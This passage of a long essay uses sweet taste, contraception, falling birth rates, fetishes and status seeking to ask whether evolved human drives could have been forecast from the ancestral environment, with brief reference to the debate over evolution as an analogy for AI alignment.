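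These predictions also describe behaviour more fully than the drive behind it. Hamilton's formula gives the share of sons, but not what a wasp notices or seeks when she lays an egg. David Shuker and Stuart West (2004) found that *Nasonia* females respond mainly to other wasps' eggs on the pupa, and less to the other wasps themselves. A forecaster could have worked out that the wasps must respond to some sign of other wasps, but she would have had to guess which sign.

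Successful predictions about what humans would do in a new situation are harder to find, but there is one good candidate. In 1891, almost twenty years before the first kibbutz, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who live closely together in their early years grow up sexually uninterested in one another. Joseph Shepher (1971) examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found none between two people who had shared a children's group throughout their first six years. Later interviews suggest that some people raised together did feel attracted to one another, so the effect may be weaker than the marriage records imply.

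Westermarck's idea applied to the kibbutz because he proposed that growing up together triggers sexual aversion. Someone who knew only that inbreeding is harmful would have expected this aversion between brothers and sisters, but would have had no reason to expect it between unrelated people who were raised together.

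## Sweet taste: what diet predicts and what it does not

The liking for sugar allows a more thorough test of prediction than any other human drive. Other mammals inherited much the same sweet receptor as humans but went on to eat very different things, so biologists can check how well an animal's diet predicts its sense of taste. They also know which genes produce the receptor and many of the molecules that activate it.

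### Meat-eaters that can't taste sugar

Cats ignore sugar, although they respond normally to bitter and sour tastes and like some amino acids, the building blocks of protein. In most mammals, the sweet receptor consists of two proteins joined together. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that the cat's gene for one of these proteins is missing 247 letters of DNA. The deletion shifts how the rest of the gene is read, so a cell would reach a stop signal less than halfway through. Six unrelated pet cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion, presumably because they inherited it from a shared ancestor.

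Cats live on meat, which contains little sugar, so a forecaster might have guessed that they could do without a sweet receptor. Peihua Jiang, Gary Beauchamp and colleagues at the Monell Chemical Senses Center in Philadelphia examined 12 related species. Seven had a broken sweet receptor gene, according to *Extensive taste loss in mammals* (2012), a news release on the work, and all seven eat only meat or fish. They included sea lions, spotted hyenas and an Asian otter. The other five, the aardwolf, Canadian otter, spectacled bear, raccoon and red wolf, had working genes. Beauchamp called the repeated loss "quite unexpected" because biologists had thought that nearly all animals could taste sweetness.

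The species mostly lost the sweet receptor independently. Scientific American's *Carnivores Have Evolved to Pick Meats over Sweets* reports that fur seals and sea lions share many of the mutations, but the harbour seal has different ones, and each of the land mammals has its own. The Monell researchers also predicted that taste would matter little to sea lions and bottlenose dolphins, because they swallow their food whole. Both turned out to have broken genes for the savoury receptor as well as the sweet one. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Massive Losses of Taste Receptor Genes in Toothed and Baleen Whales*, then found broken sweet, savoury and bitter receptor genes in all 12 whale species they examined.

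The largest count comes from Wolsan and Sato's *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* (2022). They sorted 43 species of Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and seals, by diet. They expected species that eat plants, insects or a mixed diet to keep the sweet receptor, and those that live on meat, fish or shellfish to lose it.

| | Kept the sweet receptor | Lost it |
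|---|---|---|
| **Expected to keep it** | 11 | 0 |
| **Expected to lose it** | 5 | 27 |

Diet therefore predicts correctly for 38 of the 43 species. This count overstates the evidence, because related species often inherited the same loss, and the 27 species account for only 11 separate losses. Wolsan and Sato also knew about many of these species before they made their predictions. Still, all 11 losses occurred in animals that eat little sugar.

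The five exceptions include the Canadian otter, the least weasel and the ferret. Wolsan and Sato argue that such exceptions occur because losing the sweet receptor neither helps nor harms a meat-eater, so a chance mutation that breaks the gene can spread, but this may take millions of years. It may take longer if the receptor's proteins have other uses, as they do in the gut and pancreas. The ancestors of today's otters probably switched to fish more than eight million years ago, but the first known loss of the sweet receptor among otters came less than about five million years ago. Someone who knew only the otters' diet could have predicted that they would probably lose the receptor, but not when, or which species would lose it first.

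Li and colleagues thought that losing the sweet receptor was very likely an important event in the evolution of cats' meat-eating. If so, cats' diet was partly a result of their taste, and a forecaster could not simply have started from the diet. Among otters, at least, the diet seems to have changed before the taste did.

Explaining exceptions by delay makes the theory hard to refute, though. In 2022 Wolsan and Sato said that a better counterexample would be a species that lacks a taste receptor its diet makes useful, although they added that it might have inherited the loss from an ancestor with a different diet. In *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* (2025), they report such a case for savoury taste. A group of South American weasels has no working savoury receptor, even though its members live on small animals rich in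 the compounds that the receptor detects. They suggest that an ancestor lived partly in water and ate fish or shellfish, which contain much less of these compounds when alive or freshly killed. A fossil relative with otter-like teeth gives this some support, but nobody would have proposed such an ancestor if the genes had been intact.

We could have predicted fairly safely that humans would be able to taste sugar, because our ancestors already had the receptor and ate fruit, and every species in the table with a comparable reason to keep the receptor kept it. But the comparison doesn't cover how much an animal that can taste sugar will like it.

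### Hummingbirds and a converted receptor

Birds have no gene for the protein that cats lost, probably because an early ancestor descended from meat-eating dinosaurs lost it. Hummingbirds nevertheless live largely on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) showed that hummingbirds detect sugar with their savoury receptor. The researchers put taste receptors from hummingbirds, chickens and swifts into cells in a dish and added different substances. The hummingbird's savoury receptor responded to sugar, while the chicken and swift versions responded to amino acids but not to sugar.

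The researchers changed 19 amino acids in one of the chicken receptor's two proteins to match the hummingbird's. When they paired this altered protein with the hummingbird's other receptor protein, the receptor responded to sugar. None of the smaller sets of these changes that they tried had the same effect. In Harvard Gazette's *sweet feat* (2014), Stephen Liberles, one of the researchers, compared this to changing a lock almost entirely because the new key looks so different.

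A forecaster who knew that hummingbirds would come to live on nectar could have predicted that they would like sugar. But Baldwin and colleagues propose that their new ability to taste sugar allowed hummingbirds to start using nectar. If so, a forecaster watching their insect-eating ancestors would have had no nectar diet to reason from.

She also couldn't have predicted from the diet which receptor would change, and the birds' current tastes depend partly on which one did. The converted receptor still responds to some amino acids. Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, offered wild hummingbirds strong solutions of three of these, and the birds took long drinks, much as they do of sugar water. The researchers suggest that sugar and these amino acids may taste the same to a hummingbird.

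### What else tastes sweet

Substances other than sugar also taste sweet to humans. *Natural Sweetness and Bioactivity*, a review of research on fruit, reports that sugars, artificial sweeteners and some sweet-tasting proteins can attach to different parts of the receptor. A substance therefore needn't resemble sugar to taste sweet. Aspartame consists mainly of two linked amino acids. Sucralose is closer to sugar, since chemists make it by adding three chlorine atoms to table sugar, but it is about 600 times as sweet by weight.

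Even chemists found these substances by accident. In 1976 Shashikant Phadnis was working on chlorinated sugars at Queen Elizabeth College in London, in a project with the sugar company Tate & Lyle. When his supervisor, Leslie Hough, asked him to test one of them, Phadnis misheard "test" as "taste", put some on his tongue and found it extremely sweet. James Schlatter discovered the sweetness of aspartame in 1965 when he licked his finger while working on a drug for ulcers. Unlike these chemists, the forecaster has neither the molecule nor a human tongue to try it on.

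Animals that all like sugar can respond differently to the same sweetener. Mice like sucralose but show little interest in aspartame, and South American monkeys don't seem to taste aspartame as sweet. Researchers once thought that only humans, apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia could taste aspartame as sweet, but red pandas, which eat mostly bamboo, turned out to like it too.

Wolsan and Sato describe experiments in which insect-eating bats were indifferent to three common sugars, yet their sweet taste receptor responded to an artificial sweetener. The receptor may normally detect an insect sugar that the experimenters didn't test.

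Knowing exactly what hummingbirds' converted receptor responds to is not enough to predict what they will drink. The receptor responds to erythritol, a sweetener with almost no calories, and the birds drank it as readily as sugar. It also responds to sucralose, but the birds refused sucralose, even mixed with sugar. They pulled out their beaks, shook their heads or spat, as hummingbirds do when they taste bitter plant chemicals. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that the birds' other taste receptors also affect their choices.

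### Which way a response overshoots

Some artificial objects attract animals more than their natural counterparts do. Biologists call these objects supernormal stimuli, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied many examples. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher given a choice between its own egg and a giant artificial one tried to sit on the giant one.

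In 1975, J. E. R. Staddon suggested an explanation that could help a forecaster predict in which direction such a response will overshoot. If oystercatchers sometimes come across undersized eggs that are unlikely to hatch, but never come across giant ones, selection will act against birds that prefer small eggs but not against birds that would prefer giant ones. The preference can therefore extend past the normal size on the larger side, where there was never anything to avoid. Pigeons learn in a similar way. In a 1959 experiment, they got food for pecking at light of one colour but not at a slightly yellower light, and they later pecked most at a greener light that had never brought them food.

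The same reasoning works quite well for sweetness. Fruit that wasn't sweet enough was often unripe, and hardly anything in the ancestral diet was sweeter than honey. The forecaster could therefore expect people to like foods sweeter than fruit. She would have less idea how people would respond to foods sweeter than honey, since selection could not have shaped that response in either direction. In fact, many people find very sweet foods sickly.

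The preferences of gull chicks are harder to predict. Staddon's reasoning helps only someone who already knows which features the animal responds to and what its ancestors had to avoid. A forecaster might have worked out that redness mattered to the chicks, but probably not that they would like a striped knitting needle.

### What the gut detects

Sugar and artificial sweeteners activate the same receptor on the tongue, so a forecaster who considered only taste would expect animals to like both equally. *Learning of food preferences*, a review of how animals come to like particular foods, describes an experiment in which mice could drink either a glucose solution or the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but within 48 hours they strongly preferred the glucose.

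In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference* (2020), Tan, Sisti and colleagues traced this change to nerve cells that carry signals from the gut to the brainstem. The cells respond when sugar reaches the gut but not when sweetener does. According to another review, *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar when the researchers silenced this pathway, but they still liked sweet tastes. Mice without working sweet receptors still come to prefer sugar, even though they can't taste its sweetness.

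A sweet tooth may therefore involve at least two mechanisms, an inborn liking for the taste and a learned preference for whatever delivers sugar to the gut. A forecaster who knew only about the inborn liking might have expected sweeteners to replace sugar once they became cheap. One who also knew about the learned preference would have expected people to enjoy sweeteners but still want sugar. People do still want sugar, though this may also be because it is useful in baking and some people dislike the aftertaste of sweeteners.

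The gut's response is also a proxy for energy. It seems to depend on a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the gut wall. Fructose provides energy but doesn't activate this pathway. Some molecules that resemble glucose do activate it, even though the body can't use them for energy. In the two-bottle test, mice came to prefer one of these molecules to acesulfame K, much as they had preferred glucose. So a manufacturer could presumably use a different substance to trigger the gut's response, as well as the tongue's, without providing energy.

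Researchers don't agree on all of this. In several earlier studies, animals still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after surgeons cut the branches of the vagus nerve that connect the gut to the brain. Nearly all the evidence also comes from rodents. Charles Zuker, who led the 2020 work, believes humans have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the medical institute that funds him. The 2026 review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent experiments don't show what determines children's food choices.

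### A jar of bear fat

Yudkowsky's aliens wrongly predicted how the liking for sweetness would later be expressed, guessing bear fat with honey and salt instead of ice cream. A reader who commented on the bear fat post says they were partly responsible for that example. Yudkowsky used to say that ice cream combined sugar, fat and salt to a degree that no ancestral food could match. The reader objected that our ancestors had honey, animal fat and salt, and could have eaten them together. Yudkowsky then made that combination the aliens' wrong answer.

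A blogger tested it in November 2025. According to *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), the original version of the post, the blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a Vermont company and served it with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. About ten people tried the snack. Six of them rated it out of 10, and also rated ice cream from memory.

The ice cream and the bear fat both averaged 8.5. Three people preferred the ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both a 10. Nobody gave the bear fat less than 7, though the blogger's own verdict was "maybe 6 or 7".

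The blogger listed several reasons not to make much of this. The tasters had chosen to come and had stayed to fill in the survey, and they may have enjoyed the novelty. They were also comparing the snack with ice cream from memory. The snack came with expensive honey and salt, while the ice cream they had in mind may have been ordinary. About an hour later, the blogger ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich and thought it might be worse than the bear fat, but still considered ice cream from a good local shop much better than either.

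Even so, the result slightly supports the aliens' prediction, because the people who tried the food enjoyed it, though hardly any of them had eaten it before. The blogger still thought Yudkowsky was right about what shops sell. Yudkowsky repeated that point in reply, and joked that his followers might have praised the food just to prove him wrong.

### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Several readers thought the aliens hadn't tried very hard. One argued that ease of production favours cattle over bears and sugar from plants over honey. Another added that bears are dangerous, breed slowly and are hard to fence in. They also need more land than cattle to produce the same amount of food, because they are partly carnivorous. A cow can also give milk for years without being killed.

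On this view, digestion matters too. The fat in cream is already spread through water in tiny drops, so people can eat a bowl of it, while a bowl of pure fat would make most of them sick. One reader replied that he often drank 150 millilitres of olive oil and was fine if he took 45 minutes over it. Parasites are another reason to be wary of raw bear, the food Yudkowsky described, and the blogger used rendered fat partly to avoid them.

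The domestication argument helps rule out bear fat but is less useful for predicting ice cream. Another reader pointed out that pigs and cattle would provide plenty of lard and beef fat to mix with honey and salt, yet shops sell far more ice cream. Digestion might explain the difference, but the preference for frozen cream would still need explaining. The reader who made the strongest case for predictability admitted that ice cream in particular was harder to predict, and noted that people also drink milkshakes. The aliens do better when the target is less specific. One reader suggested that if they hadn't insisted on bears and raw fat, they might have predicted maple-glazed bacon, a popular factory-made food.

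Others objected that all of this was hindsight. One of them asked the main defender of predictability whether he could do the same for a product of evolution he didn't already know about, and he didn't offer one. He said that predicting desserts from the ancestral environment was the wrong exercise, since anyone who cared about the answer would run experiments. He argued that visiting aliens could feed a few humans pure fat and observe the result. They could also have watched what people did with milk during the thousands of years between the first herds and the first ice cream.

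This is sensible advice, but it changes the question. Aliens who watch people learn to make butter and cheese are making a series of short forecasts and correcting each one, which is much easier than forecasting from the ancestral environment. It also works only if nothing irreversible happens between corrections.

Some readers thought the tasting tested the wrong thing, because people may enjoy a food without making it. Whether they make it depends on its cost and on what else they could make. A stall giving away bear fat next to one giving away ice cream would be a better test, and one reader offered to bet on the ice cream. Another replied that the queues would partly measure which food looked better or seemed more fashionable.

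But if only practical difficulties keep people from choosing bear fat, the example works against Yudkowsky's argument that a mind's choices become harder to predict as it gains the power to get what it wants. If people liked bear fat best, richer and more capable people would eat more of it, and the aliens' forecast would improve. The reader who noticed this didn't think it would happen, because people who could make any food and alter their own taste buds would probably want something much stranger than bear fat or ice cream. Nobody can test that yet, and the six ratings don't help because the tasters compared only two foods.

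## Sexual desire, contraception and falling birth rates

An observer who predicted bear fat instead of ice cream would still have been right that people would keep eating fat and sugar. Contraception is a more serious test of whether human drives could have been predicted, because it lets people satisfy one of their strongest desires without the reproduction that made selection favour it.

Before contraception was reliable, two drives were enough to produce children. Adults wanted sex, which led to pregnancy, and the people around a newborn wanted to look after it. Nobody needed to want a child beforehand. Other mammals reproduce without, as far as anyone can tell, knowing that mating leads to young. Samuelson and Swinkels's point about courtship also applies here, since an animal that already wants sex gains little from a separate desire for offspring, which sex produces anyway. A forecaster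 could have predicted both drives by watching other primates, and would have had little reason to predict a desire for children as well.

### Wanting a child in advance

Many people who have no children say they want them. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch (2007) analysed letters in which women described a longing for a baby that could be sudden, physical and at odds with their plans. The psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase (2012) found that men report this longing too, though less strongly on average. Its strength depended on how much people enjoyed contact with babies, how much crying and dirty nappies put them off, and what they expected to give up by having a child.

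This longing may be the drive to care for infants, set off by other people's babies, rather than a drive of its own. If so, people who rarely meet a baby should feel it less, so small families would tend to lead to more small families.

People with good contraception still have children, which suggests that they want children as well as sex. Birth rates overstate this desire somewhat, because not all births are planned. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that nearly half of the world's pregnancies between 2015 and 2019 were unintended. Not everyone wants children, though. When Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) surveyed 1,500 adults in Michigan, about 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted any.

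The strength of the wish for children would have been very hard to forecast. Until people could have sex without conceiving, a woman who longed for children probably had about as many as one who didn't, so selection did little to strengthen the wish.

### Small families before the pill

Foragers already had their children far apart. The demographer Nancy Howell (1979) reported that !Kung women in the Kalahari had between four and five births on average, roughly four years apart. Much of this spacing took no planning, because frequent breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy.

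Some of it was deliberate, since people have long used crude contraception as well as infanticide. Egyptian medical papyri more than 3,500 years old give contraceptive recipes, including one with crocodile dung, and in the Book of Genesis Onan withdraws to avoid fathering a child. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell (2023) suggests in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans have probably known some method since the beginning, but he cites no evidence. Many of the old herbal remedies may not have worked. Still, an observer just before farming began could have seen that people wanted sex and sometimes didn't want the baby, and could reasonably have predicted that they would use a better method if they found one.

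She would have had much more trouble predicting how few children they would choose to have. Better contraceptive technology doesn't fully explain the fall in birth rates. French couples began to have smaller families in the late eighteenth century, mainly through withdrawal and abstinence. White American women averaged about seven children in 1800 and little more than two in the 1930s, a generation before the contraceptive pill went on sale. Once people decided to have fewer children, even unreliable methods achieved most of the reduction.

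### Below replacement

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at the current rate for each age throughout her life. A population with low child mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, but the United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s because so many people are young.

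Some economists expect the turning point much sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries, and they expect the population to peak around 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

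Many rich countries are far below that level. The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its series began in 2001, according to Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026). Japan's fell to 1.14 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. South Korea's is even lower but has begun to recover. It was 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and 0.88 in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births log double-digit growth for 6th month in June* (2026).

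These rates can exaggerate a decline. If women put off having children, the rate drops for some years even if they eventually have just as many. Such delays partly explain the low rates around 2000, but most of the recoveries that followed didn't last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose rates had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

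### Rich men without more children

If people used their advantages to have more children, the rich should have the largest families. In many earlier societies, rich and powerful men did have more children than others. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed the evidence for modern urban societies and found that wealthier and more successful people had fewer. He called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", the field that explained social behaviour by its effect on fitness. The only exception he found was among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising.

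The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, suspected that successful men still did the things that used to produce children. He asked men in Quebec about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception:

NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*Pᵢ*], added up over all of a man's partners.

NPC stands for "number of potential conceptions", *p* is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, and *Pᵢ* is how many times the man had sex with partner *i* during the period. Each term is the chance that that partner would have become pregnant at least once. If *p* is 2 per cent, a man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 0.87, and a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 1.83. The score therefore rises much more with extra partners than with extra sex with the same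 partner.

Once Pérusse allowed for age, men's status had no correlation with how many children they had (*r* = 0.00). Its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16 in the whole sample and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse emphasises in his abstract that status explained "as much as 62%" of the variation in potential fertility, but that was the highest figure. The correlation of 0.16 means that status explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the whole sample.

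The sample was also weak, although Pérusse calls it representative. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa (2003) points out that it consisted of 433 acquaintances of students at two universities, and that some subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. Kanazawa repeated the test with a national American survey. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported slightly more partners and more frequent sex, after allowing for age, race, religion and marriage. Income had a very slight negative correlation with number of children.

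These results fit the idea that men kept the old drives and contraception removed their usual consequence. They support it only modestly, because the associations are small and people don't always report their sex lives accurately. The formula also assumes that men and women would have behaved the same way without contraception, when many would surely have been more careful. And status is still linked to having more children in several rich countries, where men with higher incomes have more biological children than poorer men, mainly because fewer of them remain childless.

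### Why people stop at one or two

One explanation for small families is that parents have fewer children to provide better for each. This could increase the parents' fitness if those children went on to have larger families themselves, and there is some historical evidence that it can. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014) uses genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries, and finds that moderately fertile people had more descendants in the long run than the most fertile. But families in colonial Quebec were very large by modern standards, so this is not evidence that having only one child increases fitness.

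Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested the idea on a modern population by following the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The children and grandchildren from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for the small families they came from. So parents may well be having fewer children so that each does better, but they now limit family size far beyond the point where doing so would leave them more descendants.

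A forecaster could have predicted the trade-off between having more children and investing more in each, because many animals face it and foragers already made it. She might also have guessed that parents would compare their children with their neighbours'. Forager parents could usefully give a child only so much, but parents who can pay for tutors and university have no such obvious limit.

Culture could also explain small families. People copy those they admire, who in modern societies have often put education and work before having children. In Brazil, for example, the Globo network's soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none, and Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) found that birth rates fell in areas once the network's signal reached them. A forecaster who knew that humans learn from one another could have predicted that family size would follow fashion,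 and perhaps that a fashion could lead people to have fewer children than was good for their fitness. But she couldn't have known whether people would come to admire small families or large ones.

Economists tend to stress the cost of raising children. *On Demographic Transformation* (2025) argues that educated women give up more income when they have children, and that housing, healthcare and schooling make children expensive in cities. Some parents also cite expense, including a mother in Vermont who says in NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) that it persuaded her to stop at one child.

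But cost doesn't explain the latest declines very well. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found that these declines have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, who have less income to give up by having children. Mexico City now has a lower fertility rate than Tokyo, according to Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Singapore has paid parents cash bonuses since 2001, but its fertility rate still fell to 0.87 in 2025.

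Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations fits. They conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal qualifications, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also point out that couples can only have whole numbers of children, so a small change in circumstances can lead many couples to have one child instead of two, and lower a generation's average from 1.8 to 1.3.

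That last point fits a weak wish for children better than a strong one. A career or a high rent would put fewer people off having children if they wanted them as reliably as they want food. A forecaster who suspected that selection had left this wish weak could have predicted that people would choose other things over children once there were enough other things to want. I doubt anyone could have predicted from this that fertility would fall to 1.34 births per woman, or even below the replacement level of 2.1.

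### A forecast from 1952

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, made a forecast about contraception in *The Next Million Years* (1952). He argued that humans had always kept up their numbers through a sexual instinct and a parental instinct, neither of which required a wish to have children. Contraception would let people have sex without having children. He therefore expected people who wanted children to leave more descendants than people who wanted only sex, and the wish for children to gradually become stronger and more common.

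The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous by quoting a later version of it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In it, Darwin wrote that the change might take hundreds of generations, but that if it happened "nature would have taken her revenge" and *Homo contracipiens* would have been replaced by *Homo progenitivus*. Hardin was arguing against appeals to people's conscience as a way to limit population. People who responded to such appeals would have fewer children than those who didn't, so their attitude would become less common in the next generation. He added that this would happen even if parents passed on the attitude through upbringing rather than genes.

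The forecast depends on family size running in families, and to some extent it does. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) compared the DNA of 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands, and attributed about 10 per cent of the variation in their number of children to common genetic variants. Twin studies tend to give higher figures. Genes can affect family size through health and age at marriage, for example, but Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues (1999) found signs in Danish twins that they also affect motivation. Among twins born more recently, genes influenced the age at which people first tried to have a child.

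A rough calculation shows how fast selection could raise birth rates. Suppose adults have two children on average, with a variance of two. Large families contribute more children, so the average child comes from a family of three, one more than the average for adults. If a tenth of that difference passes on through genes, the next generation will have 0.1 more children each, other things being equal. Between 1990 and 2024, the world fertility rate fell by about one child per woman. Selection could therefore be working as Darwin expected, but changing conditions would hide its effect over a single generation.

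Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) included this kind of inheritance in population projections and concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected. Birth rates have kept falling since, but that doesn't refute their conclusion, because selection can raise birth rates only if conditions stop changing so fast. Upbringing may affect birth rates sooner than genes do. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect that probably only very religious societies will keep a rate of 1.8 children per woman.

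Darwin had an advantage over our forecaster because he had seen modern contraception, but his argument required very little knowledge of the modern world. If the forecaster knew that the drives for sex and infant care had been enough to sustain reproduction, and imagined a way to separate sex from pregnancy, she could have predicted both the initial fall in births and the selection that would follow. She could not have predicted from this how far births would fall or how long the fall would last.

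### Eight billion people

Some writers deny that any of this is a failure. They care about the question because people often cite contraception as a warning about AI.

Soares thinks people plainly don't pursue fitness, and suggests thought experiments to check this. Most people would refuse an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served their genes at least as well. Most parents would also go on loving their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes, because they love the children themselves rather than the genes inside them.

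Cannell thinks that what people want is irrelevant. Humans have done more than ten thousand times better than a typical species of great ape, judged by how many copies of their genes exist. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and we don't. Individuals may use condoms, but enough others have children to keep the species going. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, made a related argument in 2024. She defines natural selection very broadly, as favouring whatever continues to exist, and finds it surprising that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago may take humanity to the stars.

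Critics reply that the survival of a species is a different measure from fitness. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole population shrinks. A commenter on Cannell's essay illustrates this with a gene that helps its carriers a little and harms everyone. Suppose an animal without the gene leaves 1 − 0.2*s* offspring, where *s* is the share of the population that carries it, and a carrier leaves 0.05 more. Carriers always leave more offspring, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 0.85 offspring, and the population shrinks by 15 per cent a generation.

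Cannell objects that by this standard a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a success if all ten survivors carried it. He also says that selection acts between groups and species as well as between genes. It does, but selection within species is usually much stronger and is the kind that shaped hunger and desire. One reader of Grace's argument pointed out that survival is useful for almost any goal. People who wanted only to make music would still try to stay alive, so humanity's survival is weak evidence about what selection made people want.

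I think both sides are right by their own measure. Humans are very numerous, but hardly any of them have as many surviving children as they could. If selection only favoured separate traits, people had no single goal to fail at, but anyone who had expected them to maximise their descendants would still have been badly wrong.

Even the larger measure depends on future birth rates. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) notes that if the below-replacement rates in the UN's projections for 2100 continued, the population would eventually reach zero. If the whole world had the European Union's current rate, each generation would be a little under two thirds the size of the last, and 8.2 billion people would fall to one in about 50 generations. That almost certainly won't happen, because groups with more children would make up a growing share of the population long before then. Cannell's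 case for human success therefore relies partly on Charles Galton Darwin's forecast coming true.

### Feet, latex and foster mothers

Contraception works because sexual desire responds to sex and not to conception. Exactly what it responds to is much harder to predict. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2023 essay on fetishes that genes can't contain the concept of a man or a woman, since people learn those concepts as they grow up. The genes have to build a brain that recognises a suitable partner from simpler signs, such as certain curves or smooth skin, and this can go wrong.

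Alexander suggests, for instance, that some people desire feet because the part of the brain that registers touch on the feet lies next to the part for the genitals, and that latex may appeal to others because it is even smoother than healthy young skin. He says he has no evidence for these explanations. The foot example is still useful because it shows a kind of error that new technology can't explain, since our ancestors had feet but not latex.

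There is better evidence that animals learn part of the trigger early in life. Keith Kendrick and colleagues (1998) had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn goats. When the males grew up, they preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species, and still did after three years among their own species. Something similar may happen in people. Magnus Enquist and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of online groups for people attracted to pregnant or breastfeeding women. The respondents had more younger siblings than expected by chance, and the link was strongest if their mother had been pregnant or nursing when they were between about one and a half and five years old.

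Other triggers seem to need no learning. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) found male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The bottles resembled a very large female because they were shiny and brown, with small bumps near the base. A forecaster who knew that male beetles look for something big, brown and bumpy could have predicted that they would respond to some objects that weren't beetles, but not that people would leave beer bottles by the road.

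She would have known less about humans, because so much depends on what a child happens to see. She could have expected most adults to desire other adults, since ancestors who didn't would have left few descendants. She would probably also have listed pictures of attractive people, because sight matters so much in human attraction. She would have learned from the lambs that early experience can attach desire to the wrong thing, but she could not have known which things modern children would grow up around.

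## Status seeking and art: whether the objects of a desire can be foreseen

People have to learn what will win them status, much as they partly learn what attracts them sexually. Skill with a bow earns status in some places, and a doctorate or a high score in a video game earns it in others. A forecaster could have predicted that people would want others to look up to them, but could not have listed what they would do to achieve that. Art is even harder to predict, because researchers disagree about whether people have a separate desire for it.

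### Deference from fear and from admiration

A chimpanzee gains rank largely by fighting, threatening and making allies. Humans do too, but they often defer to people they have no reason to fear, such as a respected surgeon. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, use "dominance" for rank that depends on force or threats and "prestige" for deference that people give freely.

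One account traces prestige to learning. An ancestor who copied the best hunter in the camp probably did better than one who copied whoever was nearest, so selection favoured people who could tell who was successful. But a learner has to spend time near the hunter, who may not want company. Learners therefore flattered good hunters to be allowed to stay close. This deference also helps newcomers. A boy who can't yet judge hunting skill can start by copying the man everyone else defers to.

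The forecaster could have predicted that humans would compete for dominance, because so many other animals do. In *Dominance rank and female reproductive success*, Shivani and colleagues combined 444 results from 187 studies of 86 mammal species. They found that high rank consistently helps females reproduce, although journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found a benefit. The precedent for prestige in other species is much less clear. To predict it, the forecaster would have had to realise how much humans depend on learning from one another. She could have seen this once they were making tools too complicated for one person to invent.

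### Status and children in 33 societies

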